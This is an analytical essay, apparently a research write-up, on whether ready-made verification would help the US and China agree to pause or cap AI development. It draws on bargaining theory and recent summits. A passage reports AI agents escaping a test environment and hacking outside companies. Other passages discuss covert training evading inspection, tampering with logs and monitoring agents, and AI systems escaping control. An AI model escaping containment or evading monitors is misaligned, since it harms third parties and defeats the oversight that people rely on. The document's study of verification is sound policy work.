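# Ready-made verification and AI restraint bargaining between rival powers

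## Why rivals who both want restraint may still fail to agree

A restraint deal in artificial intelligence (AI) is an agreement between rival powers to pause AI development or cap it at a set limit. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have no such deal. A common objection to proposals for one is that each government would suspect the other of continuing in secret. The usual reply is verification, which is any process by which one side checks whether the other is keeping an agreement. Verification capacity consists of the tested instruments, trained inspectors, procedures and institutions needed to do this. Governments can build that capacity before talks begin or once they are under way.

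Whether ready-made verification would matter depends on why rivals fail to agree. Political scientists have a fairly precise account of such failures, though they developed it to explain war.

### Fearon's puzzle

This account comes from *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon. Wars are destructive, and both sides know this before they start. If they agreed beforehand to roughly the outcome that fighting would produce, each would keep what the war would have destroyed. Saying that a government went to war because it expected to gain more than it lost therefore explains little, because it leaves open why the two governments did not find a settlement that both would have preferred to fighting.

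Fearon illustrated this with two people dividing $100. If they agree on a split, they keep the money. Either can instead start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100. Fighting is therefore worth $30 on average to each person (half of $100, minus $20). That $30 is each person's outside option, meaning what they can expect without a deal, and neither should accept less. But any split that gives each of them more than $30 is better for both than fighting. Deals like these, which both sides prefer to no deal, make up the bargaining range.

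Suppose that side A would win with probability *p*, and that fighting would cost A and B the amounts *a* and *b*, measured as shares of the prize. A will accept any share above *p* − *a*, and B will let A have any share below *p* + *b*. The range of acceptable deals is as wide as the two costs combined, which is $40 in this example. A change in relative strength moves the range without changing its width. If A has a 70 percent chance of winning, the range for A's share runs from $50 to $90. This result assumes that the two sides can divide the prize finely and that neither leader prefers an even chance of winning everything to a certain half.

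Private information is one reason two rational governments may fail to settle within the range. Suppose that each person in the example feels certain of winning. Each then values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them $80. The two could try to resolve this by sharing what they know, but each has a motive to bluff because looking strong brings better terms, so neither believes what the other says.

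Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought their victory almost certain and made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance of winning if it attacked immediately, and Japan had far better intelligence about its opponent than Russia did. Japan could not use that knowledge in negotiations. The Russians would have dismissed a bare claim of Japanese strength, and an explanation detailed enough to convince them would have revealed the plan of attack.

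Even rivals who know everything about each other can fail to agree because of a commitment problem. Both want the deal, but at least one would later gain by breaking it and cannot credibly promise not to. Fearon illustrated this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to kill the other by stealth, at no risk, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can count on the other to keep the peace. In a long relationship, the threat of retaliation can deter betrayal, but it doesn't protect the gunslingers because the one betrayed would be dead and unable to retaliate.

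The $100 example can also show this. If whoever strikes first wins 60 percent of the time instead of 50, each person needs at least $40 to leave the other alone, so only splits that give each between $40 and $60 will hold. At 70 percent each needs $50, so only an even split will hold. At 75 percent each needs $55, which adds up to more than $100, so no split will hold. Many splits would still be better for both than an even fight, but neither side could trust the other to keep them.

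Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of striking first, they did not reason that one side would attack whatever the diplomats agreed. He thought such advantages more likely narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept, which makes every other obstacle to agreement worse. Shifting power also creates a commitment problem, because a rising state cannot bind itself today not to use its greater strength later.

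The remaining obstacle is a prize that nobody can split, such as a throne. Fearon found this explanation less compelling because governments can usually add money or a concession on another issue, take turns, or draw lots. When they won't, the reason is usually domestic politics. Powell (2006), also writing on the causes of war, argued that indivisible stakes are really commitment problems. Two claimants could settle the throne by drawing lots if they could trust the loser to accept the result.

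None of this predicts when a particular war will happen. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) replied that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and likened explaining any single war to explaining why a coin toss came up "heads". Similarly, a commitment problem between two powers makes a restraint deal fragile but not impossible.

### From a war to a race

The argument about war also applies to an AI race, because both sides lose something by racing and neither can be sure how the race will end. In talks on a pause or a cap, the alternative to a deal is usually a continued race. The losses from racing include the money spent, the harm from accidents and the risk that someone loses control of a powerful system. The bargaining range is as wide as the two sides' combined losses, so it depends heavily on how dangerous each government believes the race to be. A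 government that expects to win and thinks the danger is slight has little reason to make concessions for a pause.

The evidence on what the two governments believe is mixed. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) notes that a Chinese policy framework of September 2026 explicitly adds loss of control to its list of AI risks, while Chinese officials publicly dismiss existential threats as American fearmongering. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Neither position amounts to a preference for mutual restraint. This section therefore assumes that both powers want restraint, either privately now or later, after a bad scare.

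Rivals who both want restraint would still have to agree on terms, such as when a pause begins, how high a cap is set, and perhaps who may buy which chips. A leader that gives itself a 70 percent chance of winning will want terms that preserve most of its lead, and the trailing power will suspect that the leader has inflated the figure. Developers keep some of their strongest models unreleased, so neither government can easily tell how far ahead or behind it is. Proving strength also carries the risk that Japan faced in 1904, because a demonstration that persuades a rival may also help it catch up.

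Rivals can compromise on caps, dates and chip quotas, even though being first to some decisive system can look like a prize that only one side can win. If the terms left one side short, governments could make up the difference with trade or shared access. A more serious obstacle is doubt about whether the rival would keep to the terms.

Rivals who both want restraint may still fail to agree because of how each may rank the outcomes. Each side would most like to advance while the rival stands still. Its second choice is mutual restraint, its third is a race, and its last is to stand still while the rival advances. Both sides therefore prefer restraint to a race, but each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. A secret advance made while the other side keeps the agreement is called a breakout. Whether the cheated side can recover from one depends on how much advantage a few months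 of secret progress give. The threat to resume racing may be enough to hold the deal together if the cheated side can recover after finding out, but not if the advance is decisive.

The ranking could also be wrong. A government that feared losing control of its own most advanced systems would see little to gain from a breakout, since cheating would expose it to the danger that made it want a pause. It would like mutual restraint best, and would race only if it expected the rival to race. Game theorists call this pattern a stag hunt, and Fearon thought that two states should be able to resolve it easily by communicating. So a dispute about how much verification a pause needs can really be about whether the technology gained by cheating would be a weapon or a danger to the cheater. But communication resolves a stag hunt only if each side can tell that the other really prefers mutual restraint,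 and a government that planned to cheat would also claim to be afraid of losing control.

### Detecting, judging and answering a violation

Verification gives rivals evidence of what each side is doing, but it doesn't enforce a deal. Someone still has to decide what the evidence shows and respond to any violation. Talk of "verifying a pause" tends to treat gathering evidence, judging it, and responding to it as one task, but a deal can fail at any of the three.

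Detecting a violation means noticing something that the agreement forbids or that the other side did not declare, such as an unlisted data center or a listed one that draws far more power than its stated work requires. Judging how much the violation matters is a separate skill. The extra power might feed a forbidden training run or serve a rush of ordinary customers. A forbidden run might have produced a large advance or failed, and a company might have started it without its government's knowledge. Answering the violation means taking away the violator's gain, for instance by restarting one's own halted program. The injured side must do this within the response window, the time left to answer a discovered breakout before it becomes decisive.

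A hypothetical example shows how the tasks interact. Suppose a breakout becomes decisive after six months and inspectors detect it after one, leaving five months to respond. The two governments then argue for four months over what the inspectors found, and the injured side needs three more to restart its program, so its response comes two months too late. Even with instant detection, it would be a month late. If the two sides had agreed in advance on what counts as a serious violation, and so cut the argument to one month, the response would come a month before the breakout became decisive.

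On those figures, better sensors would not save the deal. They would also do little to deter cheating, because a government that expects its rivals to catch it but not to stop it in time has little reason to hold back. Verification capacity therefore has to include procedures for judging evidence as well as instruments for gathering it, and even then deterrence depends on what the injured side can and will do in response.

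### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

US-China diplomacy has not reached any of these tasks. Earlier in 2026, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). On September 20, days before Xi's state visit to Washington, Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented this as a communication channel rather than a treaty, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The US kept AI chip export controls out of the talks, although they are the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen.

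The summit of September 23 to 25 produced an agreement of this kind. A White House fact sheet, quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (Yonhap, 2026), announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" (super intelligence is Trump's preferred name for AI). The dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, with another exchange promised by November. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both the channel and the dialogue, according to *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Associated Press, 2026), which reported no major breakthroughs in the summit as a whole. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would have to tell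 the other.

Such a channel could stop an accident from turning into a confrontation. It does little about a breakout, because each government decides what to report, and a government hiding a violation would not report it.

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The account from China's state news agency, Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi called for the two countries to guard against its safety risks and keep it under human control. Trump told reporters that the two had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Thorbecke, who had hoped for more, blamed mutual distrust for the thin result. Bessent went further than Trump. AsiaOne reported that he told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans must take part in any military decision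 that uses AI. Xinhua's account does not mention a military agreement, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week later neither side had explained how one would work. In the week of the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centers abroad.

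As of early December 2026, none of the reported commitments is a pause or a cap, and none includes a way to check it. The promise about military decisions would be unusually hard to check, because an outside observer cannot tell from a strike whether an officer approved it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

It is hard to infer a cause from this record. Two governments might well settle for a hotline and a sentence about human control either because they wanted a pause but saw no way to check one, or because they did not want a pause at all.

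### Would ready verification help?

Verification capacity that exists before a crisis might make offers of restraint credible, shorten the talks and change which side gains by waiting. Some argue that governments should build it before they need it, because preparing instruments and inspectors takes longer than leaders are likely to stay willing to make a deal. Others argue that the missing ingredient is political will rather than technology, and that governments that wanted a deal would find ways to check it. Others warn that monitoring can leave fewer deals that both sides would accept, since the access that proves compliance can also expose secrets or weaknesses to a rival. Still others hold that a power should not trade away its position even for a deal it can check, because a rival that keeps every term may still end up stronger.

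## The view that verification should be built before it is needed

Those who want verification built early argue that rivals who distrust each other cannot make a restraint deal without it, and that the capacity to verify takes years to build. Leaders may be willing to make such a deal for only weeks or months, often after a shock, and a government that starts building during this political window will not finish before it closes. Building now would let the government use the capacity if a window opens. If none does, it will have lost the money it spent.

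### Deals that distrust rules out

Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that states without verification can lose deals they would otherwise want. They compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does. They also say that investing in verification now widens the political choices available later. Their historical example is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which they credit partly to new ways of verifying missiles.

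Some American statements are consistent with this. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes an interview in which Vice President JD Vance considered whether the United States would pause frontier AI development if the risks became intolerable. He said "I don't know", partly because China might not pause too. Beall (2025) testified to a House committee that with appropriate verification "maybe there could be a deal" with China on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

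Advocates can read both remarks as offers whose conditions verification might satisfy. That is a generous reading of Vance, who gave China as only part of the reason he didn't know. A politician who doesn't want to pause can also safely say that it depends on China as long as nobody can check what China does, and working verification would at least remove that excuse.

Verification cannot produce a deal if no terms are acceptable to both sides. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, relays the objection that China will not accept staying behind and the United States will insist on staying ahead. If so, such terms may not exist. Mowshowitz agrees that terms would be hard to find, but argues that many agreements looked impossible until the pressure for them became strong enough.

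### Years to build, months to use

A pause or a cap mostly restricts what happens inside data centers. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify such rules today, but that inspectors probably could after a few years of intense work. Engineers would have to design special monitoring hardware and install it in data centers. The two sides would also need a jointly checked data center where they could test one side's claims without revealing its secrets to the other. Early investment would help much less with some other promises, such as rules for AI-enabled weapons, where they expect only limited verification even after five years of serious effort.

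Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives a shorter estimate, one to two years, for technology that could monitor data centers. (Its author has recommended grants to organizations working on that technology.) The two estimates are not directly comparable, because Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed difficult conditions, in which developers can spread training across many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, and the rules cover even the secret work of intelligence agencies. A deal that exempted secret sites could be ready sooner, but those sites would be the obvious place to cheat.

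An emergency might shorten either estimate, since frightened governments spend freely and waive procurement rules, but money would not remove every delay. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya calls for cryptographers, chip and network engineers, hardware security specialists, and companies that can prepare supply chains for large-scale deployment. Each government would also want time to check that a rival was not using the devices in its data centers to spy on it.

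The length of a political window is more of a guess. Winter and Bullock warn in *Radical Optionality* that governments that wait until the risks of AI are "unmistakable" will probably have missed their chance to respond proportionately. They were writing mainly about domestic regulation, where a government can hire staff and pass laws by itself. Verification between rivals is harder to prepare alone because the rival has to accept it. The United States could not use even a tested device for verification until Beijing agreed to install it.

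Shocks can change minds, at least for a while. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman, a leading proponent of faster AI development, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training. He later suggested that society might need a slower pace to protect itself. But only one company paused, and it didn't need a deal with a rival to do so.

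In Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security saw a "policy window" opening after a Trump-Xi summit. The talks since then have produced a hotline and a dialogue but no restraint. Leaders may be willing to talk about AI but not to limit it, so advocates need to say whether they are preparing for a window for talks or for limits.

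Suppose that verification capacity takes 24 months to build and a window for agreement lasts six. A government that starts building when the window opens will finish 18 months after it closes, so it needs a head start of at least 18 months to finish in time. A shorter head start helps only if the two sides can begin with crude checks and improve them later.

The same kind of estimate gives a rough value for the option. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a window for a deal opens in the next few years, and that ready verification raises the chance of a workable deal in that window from 20 percent to 50 percent. Building it then adds three percentage points to the overall chance of a deal (10 percent of 30). Someone who thinks an AI race could end in catastrophe would pay billions of dollars for that increase. But someone who thinks that governments lack the will to stop, and that verification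 tools would be built quickly if governments had that will, would put the improvement near zero instead of 30 points, and would consider the option a bad buy even at a low price.

### What its advocates want built

The broadest call for early work was "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from AI company employees released on July 28, 2026. The signers warned that automated AI research could accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that research, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Zvi, who reproduces the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signers and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

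The signers asked for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, writes that the tools are for use if slowing ever becomes necessary. This probably helps explain why so many people signed. Someone who expects never to want a pause can still support having the option, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many would back an actual pause.

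The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, tried to turn the letter into policy. It considered the signers' claims plausible but uncertain, and thought "pacing" was too vague. Under its proposal, experts would first identify the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, it would have incentives to shift staff and compute (the chips, data centers and power used to train and run AI models) to safety research or to spreading existing AI more widely.

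Six of the institute's 23 recommendations concern verification. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, would lead a consortium with industry to build and deploy prototypes. The consortium would set up hardware testbeds, run prize competitions and coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data center. The government's defense and science research agencies would fund further work, and intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor foreign compute without the owner's cooperation. Separately, the institute wants American officials to use the new dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, which would partly answer the objection that one side cannot build this capacity alone.

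The institute chose measures it expects to be useful even if the risks turn out to be small. It also fears what an unprepared government might do under public pressure, such as imposing a broad ban on new data centers. By this argument, preparation has some value even if the United States and China never reach an agreement.

Other items on the list could make agreement harder. The institute recommends tightening controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead, which it says would give Washington more time and leverage. Beijing has pressed to reopen those controls. An administration that adopted the whole list would build the tools for a deal but also give China a new reason to suspect its terms.

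Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) describes two companies that are already building parts of the system. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is assembling a pilot on a rack of Nvidia chips. Devices on the network record traffic so a checker can rerun some of the declared work and see whether the results match. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification mechanisms and publishes the results, including the failures. Both companies stand to gain from the spending they recommend, although publishing failures is a good sign.

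Egan advises having verification technology ready before governments agree on what to govern. This works for general-purpose tools, but Amodo acknowledges that other tools can check only one particular claim, and it asks companies and governments which claims matter most. Which claims matter depends on the deal. A complete pause on training would require proof that chips are only running finished models, while a cap might require proof that a training run follows agreed code and data. A government that guessed the terms wrong could spend years perfecting a check for a deal that nobody wants.

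Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse propose to avoid this problem with chips whose rules can be updated. A secure processor would monitor the instructions going to and from each chip and block forbidden ones, and an agreed group of countries could change the rules as the deal or the technology changed. This would keep more options open, but manufacturers would have to build the hardware into enough chips before an opportunity for a deal arose, and it would do little about chips already in use.

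### Plan A

*AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026 by the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, gives the most detailed picture of a deal that would need all this. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 under an agreement called Plan A. The group offers the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

According to *Executive summary* by hardlyworking1, Plan A begins with a stopgap in which each country declares its compute and all new training runs stop while the two sides negotiate a lasting arrangement. Inspectors would probably check the pause by confirming that data centers were only running existing models. This is much simpler than judging which kinds of training are safe, and it would let governments act while it was politically possible, before they had settled the details.

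The lasting deal depends on counting chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, which only a few companies design and manufacture. They would trace existing chips through sales records and the enormous power demands of large data centers, and the planners expect to find 98.5 percent of them. All these chips would then go to licensed data centers open to the other side's auditors. Training would resume under a capability ceiling that both countries would raise together.

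Under the main option in *AI 2040 transparency plan*, frontier companies would also publish nearly all their algorithms, code and documentation, while the trained models stayed inside the data centers. A more guarded alternative would put researchers and compute inside a secure boundary, give American and Chinese auditors access, and strictly limit what could leave. The guarded version would also need secure sites and cleared auditors to be ready in advance.

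Plan A covers how to respond to violations as well as how to detect them. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, project leader Daniel Kokotajlo proposes that if the deal collapses, the compute built since it began should be destroyed. Each side might hold kill switches for the other's new data centers, or the two might build those data centers in third countries, where an attack would be less likely to start a war. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that verification would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. These figures make the option look cheap compared with what companies already spend on AI.

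Hidden chips are the main technical worry. A passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that the United States also carries out its side competently. The one-year head start suggests that preparing in public may have a drawback, because a government that sees verification coming has longer to hide chips unless the other side starts counting them just as early.

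The planners nevertheless consider political collapse more likely than a successful secret project. In the discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan cites the team's estimate of a roughly 10 percent chance that a covert project would match top human experts undetected before 2040. The estimated chance that the deal would dissolve or badly weaken by then is about 50 percent. Even if good verification helps two governments reach an agreement, it may not give them enough reason to stay in it.

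*Additional research for Plan A* expects political will to grow as AI disrupts more of the world, but warns that covert projects become much more worrying if the deal starts after AI has begun to drive its own development. Waiting for more political support may therefore make a deal harder to protect. The paper also says that Plan A probably won't happen, because it needs the US government to depart from the status quo, and gives the team's estimate of a 5 to 20 percent chance of something like it.

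Kokotajlo now favors regulating AI in the United States first and then inviting China to match the rules. American inspectors would gain experience before any summit. Kokotajlo also expects the American rules to slow Chinese developers, because they build heavily on American advances. But this approach would not give Chinese inspectors the same experience, or any reason to trust equipment that only Americans had tested.

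## The view that political will is missing, not technology

Some advocates of restraint think governments don't need to wait for better verification tools. Governments already know how to send inspectors, audit sales records and photograph buildings from space. On this view, they could start checking compliance with an AI deal within weeks, but their leaders don't want a deal yet.

This view seems to contradict Harack and colleagues, who judge that nobody could verify rules for data centers today. But much of the missing verification equipment is meant to protect each side's secrets, and two governments frightened enough to open their AI companies to each other could do without it.

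### Inspectors inside the companies

Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, propose that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. The two researchers, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, call this whole-lab inspection. Inspectors could walk through offices and data centers, question employees and examine hardware. They would also have read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of compute use. They would see roughly what a company's head of security sees.

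Choussat and Khoja say this requires no new technology because the companies already collect the evidence. They write that most of the companies record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data, and keep logs of experiments and computing jobs. A company would mostly have to give inspectors access to these records. Inspectors could search them with AI agents, either the company's own or outside ones they trusted. The outside agents seem much safer, since a company that wanted to hide a training run could tamper with its own agents as well as its logs.

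This access would let inspectors check rules that outside sensors could not. If a deal banned AI systems from carrying out AI research on their own, a power meter could not distinguish that work from answering customers. Inspectors could start with the jobs that used the most compute, read the code and ask the engineers what each job was for. They could also check how long agents worked unsupervised and whether any AI system had started a training run by itself. Another rule could limit post-training, the later stage of training that improves a model's skills. Inspectors could measure how much a model improved and see which skills the training data targeted, so a deal could allow training for safety or medicine while forbidding broader gains.

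On-site inspectors could also shorten arguments over what the evidence meant. An inspector who noticed an unexplained surge in computing could ask about it the same day.

Inspectors at known companies would not find a secret project elsewhere. To detect one, Choussat and Khoja rely on the small number of firms that make advanced chips. Auditors would use those firms' production and sales records to count the chips, subtract those in declared data centers, and look for the rest with satellite images and electricity data. Like the similar count in Plan A, this could still miss a small share of the world's compute.

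If either country refused access, Choussat and Khoja would fall back on coercion, such as export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers, and cyberattacks that corrupt training data or damage chips. This is the least convincing part of the proposal. Washington already restricts chip sales to China, and Beijing has not offered inspections in return. Sabotage might slow a rival, but a country under attack seems unlikely to admit the attacker's inspectors.

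They hope coercion won't be necessary. Mass unemployment, AI-assisted terrorism and AI systems that escape control would hurt both the United States and China, wherever the technology came from. They think China would have strong reasons to accept a reciprocal audit if the United States slowed its own companies first and then offered one. They expect the audits to do little damage to secrecy because they think rivals can steal AI secrets anyway. They also note that American and Soviet inspectors once counted warheads at each other's bases.

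Whole-lab inspection would take preparation even if it requires no new technology. Each government would have to find inspectors who understand frontier AI research and can read the other side's language. The two governments would also have to agree on what inspectors may copy, whom they may question and who settles disputes. No government has yet tried such an inspection on a rival's AI company.

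### A crude deal to buy time

Another plan, from September 2026, also relies on existing methods, but only until better ones are ready. It begins when a US president becomes alarmed about superintelligence and calls AI executives and security advisers to the White House. Its model is the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which roughly 15 people made the key decisions over 13 days. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, by contrast, took three years to negotiate and two more to implement.

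Under the plan, the government first rushes to decide what it wants and reach an interim deal, which takes about two to four weeks. The interim deal lasts around three months and puts strict requirements on the largest data centers so that nobody trains a model capable of recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI, with people no longer in control of the process). Meanwhile, the government works as hard as it can on a durable deal that would bring in Congress, other countries and a mature verification program. People could build superintelligence later if they wanted to and knew how to do it safely.

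The interim deal would start with the president asking leading American companies to sign a voluntary charter setting out what they will not do and how they will check one another. The United States could go some way alone because it is ahead, but supporters of the plan don't think it should go far without China. Under the charter, companies would keep developing AI at first and slow down as they approached recursive self-improvement. This makes the plan easier to win support for than an immediate stop, but also easier to mistime, because someone has to recognize the threshold before it is crossed.

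The government would verify compliance using sources its security officials already trust, such as spies, satellites, export data and inspections. Probably only a few data centers could run the training in question, so officials could concentrate on those. Some checks could be very simple. Training a large model requires fast network links between thousands of chips, and an inspector can see whether that equipment is installed. This check reveals almost nothing about a company's research, but it leaves a large gap because chips without fast links can still run experiments that improve algorithms.

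### Which work can wait

Supporters of the scramble plan would postpone most work on elaborate monitoring hardware and cryptographic proofs of training. They expect that officials in a crisis would not immediately trust unfamiliar tools, and that funding and staff would multiply once leaders care. By one estimate, fewer than 100 people now work full time on verifying frontier AI, and a crisis could increase that number 100 or even 1,000 times. The US government provided about $4.6 trillion in COVID relief, and a tiny fraction of that would far exceed all spending to date on AI verification. Advanced AI systems might also do some of the research.

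If labor were all that mattered, 100 people working for a year now on a complicated device would make it ready less than four days sooner. A later staff of 10,000 could do the same 100 person-years of work in that time.

But some steps take time however many people work on them. Suppose a durable system takes 24 months to build. More people could share 16 months of that work, but the other eight go to steps that nobody can hurry much, such as manufacturing chips, running long tests and letting the rival's engineers take the devices apart. A hundred times the staff would cut the 16 months to about five days, but the job would still take more than eight months, and the three-month interim deal would have run out.

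If engineers had finished six of the eight slow months of work before the crisis, a hundred times the staff could complete the rest in a little over two months, before the interim deal expired. These numbers are invented, but they suggest starting early on the steps that money can't speed up later. Some of those steps probably involve the elaborate hardware that the scramble plan would postpone.

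The published estimates also give some reason to doubt that a crash program would finish in time. Even if it took one year, the low end of Astral Codex Ten's estimate for data center monitoring, the two governments would have to renew a three-month deal three times. Either could leave at each renewal, perhaps after its fear had faded. Choussat and Khoja are more hopeful and think that joint inspections alone could support many years of delay. If they are right, better tools are less urgent, but both governments would have to tolerate foreign inspectors throughout.

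Supporters of the scramble plan do want some things ready beforehand, including inspection procedures, a count of chips through the supply chain, satellite and heat monitoring, and attestation, in which a chip produces a signed report of the software it is running. They also want someone to draft the memo the president would need, covering each side's outside option and what Washington might offer Beijing. They suggest prizes to attract people from intelligence and arms control who have never worked on AI.

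Much of this would fit into the consortium that the Institute for Progress recommends. The dispute with those who want verification built early is over which capacity to prepare and how much the early work is worth. Even people who like the scramble plan disagree about how much early work there is to do. One sympathetic reader struggled to think of more than a couple of weeks' worth, which seems too low if the work includes procedures that China would accept.

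Attestation is a good candidate because parts of it already exist. Confidential computing, a commercial technology, protects data while a processor is using it and can let an outsider confirm which program ran. An article in Lawfare argues that it is "probably enough to get us started" with verification. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have piloted a version for oversight, and the article says others could use it at scale today. But that pilot involved a company cooperating with a friendly government. A rival state would control the building and the chips, and might be able to extract the secret keys that make attestation reports trustworthy.

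### When the rival says no

The main problem with crude methods is that they need more access, so a rival might refuse a deal that governments could check within weeks. War on the Rocks cites a comparison by Vaynman and Volpe between missiles and biological weapons. Missile silos are large, fixed and fairly easy to recognize from outside. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it may hold valuable commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. AI companies are much more like the fermenter plant, since the same chips and employees can do both permitted and forbidden work.

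A refusal to admit inspectors would leave much unverified. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by what they require. Some need little or no access to the suspected country, some need its approval, and others depend on rules about advanced hardware. If China refused, the United States would still have satellites and spies. These might find an undeclared data center, but it would be hard to tell from them whether a declared one was serving customers or doing forbidden research.

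In the online discussion of *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a critic said that inspectors would not get into classified sites and that security agencies would resist giving up an advantage in such an important technology. A defender replied that counting chips would show whether a secret site could hold enough of them to matter. If a country kept inspectors out, its rival could treat the refusal as grounds for sabotage, much as states have attacked nuclear enrichment plants.

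That reply works better against a weak state than between the United States and China. Both are nuclear powers, and both have military uses for AI that they will want to keep secret. Each military has to let in the other's inspectors unless the two countries exempt classified sites, which would give a cheater somewhere to work.

Access is already a sensitive subject in the official talks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that competition over chips, talent and military uses leaves any US-China discussion of AI safety vulnerable to worries about access and verification. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) treat human oversight as one of three complementary approaches, alongside technical proofs and monitoring built into infrastructure. The researchers, who include Chinese and Western members, conclude that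 finding practical arrangements both countries would accept will take more research and testing. But they were writing in ordinary times, and leaders in a crisis might accept arrangements that would now seem absurd.

Better verification tools could reduce how much intrusion leaders have to accept. Amodo wants systems that let outsiders check a few narrow claims while the company being checked withholds its models, training data and customers' data. A president who would never let Chinese officials read an American company's internal messages might agree to a sealed device in its data center. The political will a deal needs therefore depends partly on the technology available to check it, and some of the apparent lack of will may be reluctance to accept crude inspections.

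A severe AI scare that both governments shared might make them willing to let inspectors in. In a milder crisis, leaders might want some restraint but still fear each other more than AI, and they would be much less likely to accept inspections.

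## The view that monitoring can shrink the room for a deal

More monitoring may make a deal easier to reach only up to a point, though advocates of early preparation and advocates of crude inspections both assume that it helps. An inspector who confirms that a data center is not training a forbidden model may also learn how its owner trains permitted ones, which military projects share the building, and where a saboteur could do the most damage. Because of this transparency-security trade-off, a government that fully intends to comply will still refuse monitoring if the exposure is bad enough.

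### A floor and a ceiling on access

The fullest account of this problem is Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). The two political scientists ask why rivals in an arms race don't settle and save the cost, as Fearon asked about war. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain this, since a government can prove that it isn't arming by letting its rival look, and their model explains why it might prefer not to.

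In the model, state B might arm and state A wants to prevent it. In each round, A either acts against B at a loss to itself, for example by attacking or building up its own arms, or offers B a share of whatever they are disputing. B decides whether to admit monitors and whether to spend money on arming, which may fail. Once B has new weapons, A must offer more to avoid a fight, so without a deal B tries to arm, and A either tolerates this or acts against B. Under a deal, B doesn't try to arm and A rewards it with better offers, which end if A catches B cheating.

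B will keep its word only if it stands to lose more by cheating than it could gain. Leaving out a discount for the wait between rounds, the condition is:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*

Here *k* is what a secret attempt to arm costs B, λ is the chance that it succeeds, and *G* is how much better off success would leave B than punishment would. *S* is the largest reward that A can offer for compliance, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an attempt that has failed so far. B will reveal a successful attempt itself, to get better terms. Suppose that *k* is 1, λ is 10 percent, *G* is 50 and *S* is 10. Cheating is then worth 4 to B, not counting the reward B might lose. The expected loss of that reward reaches 4 only if monitoring exposes at least a third of failed attempts.

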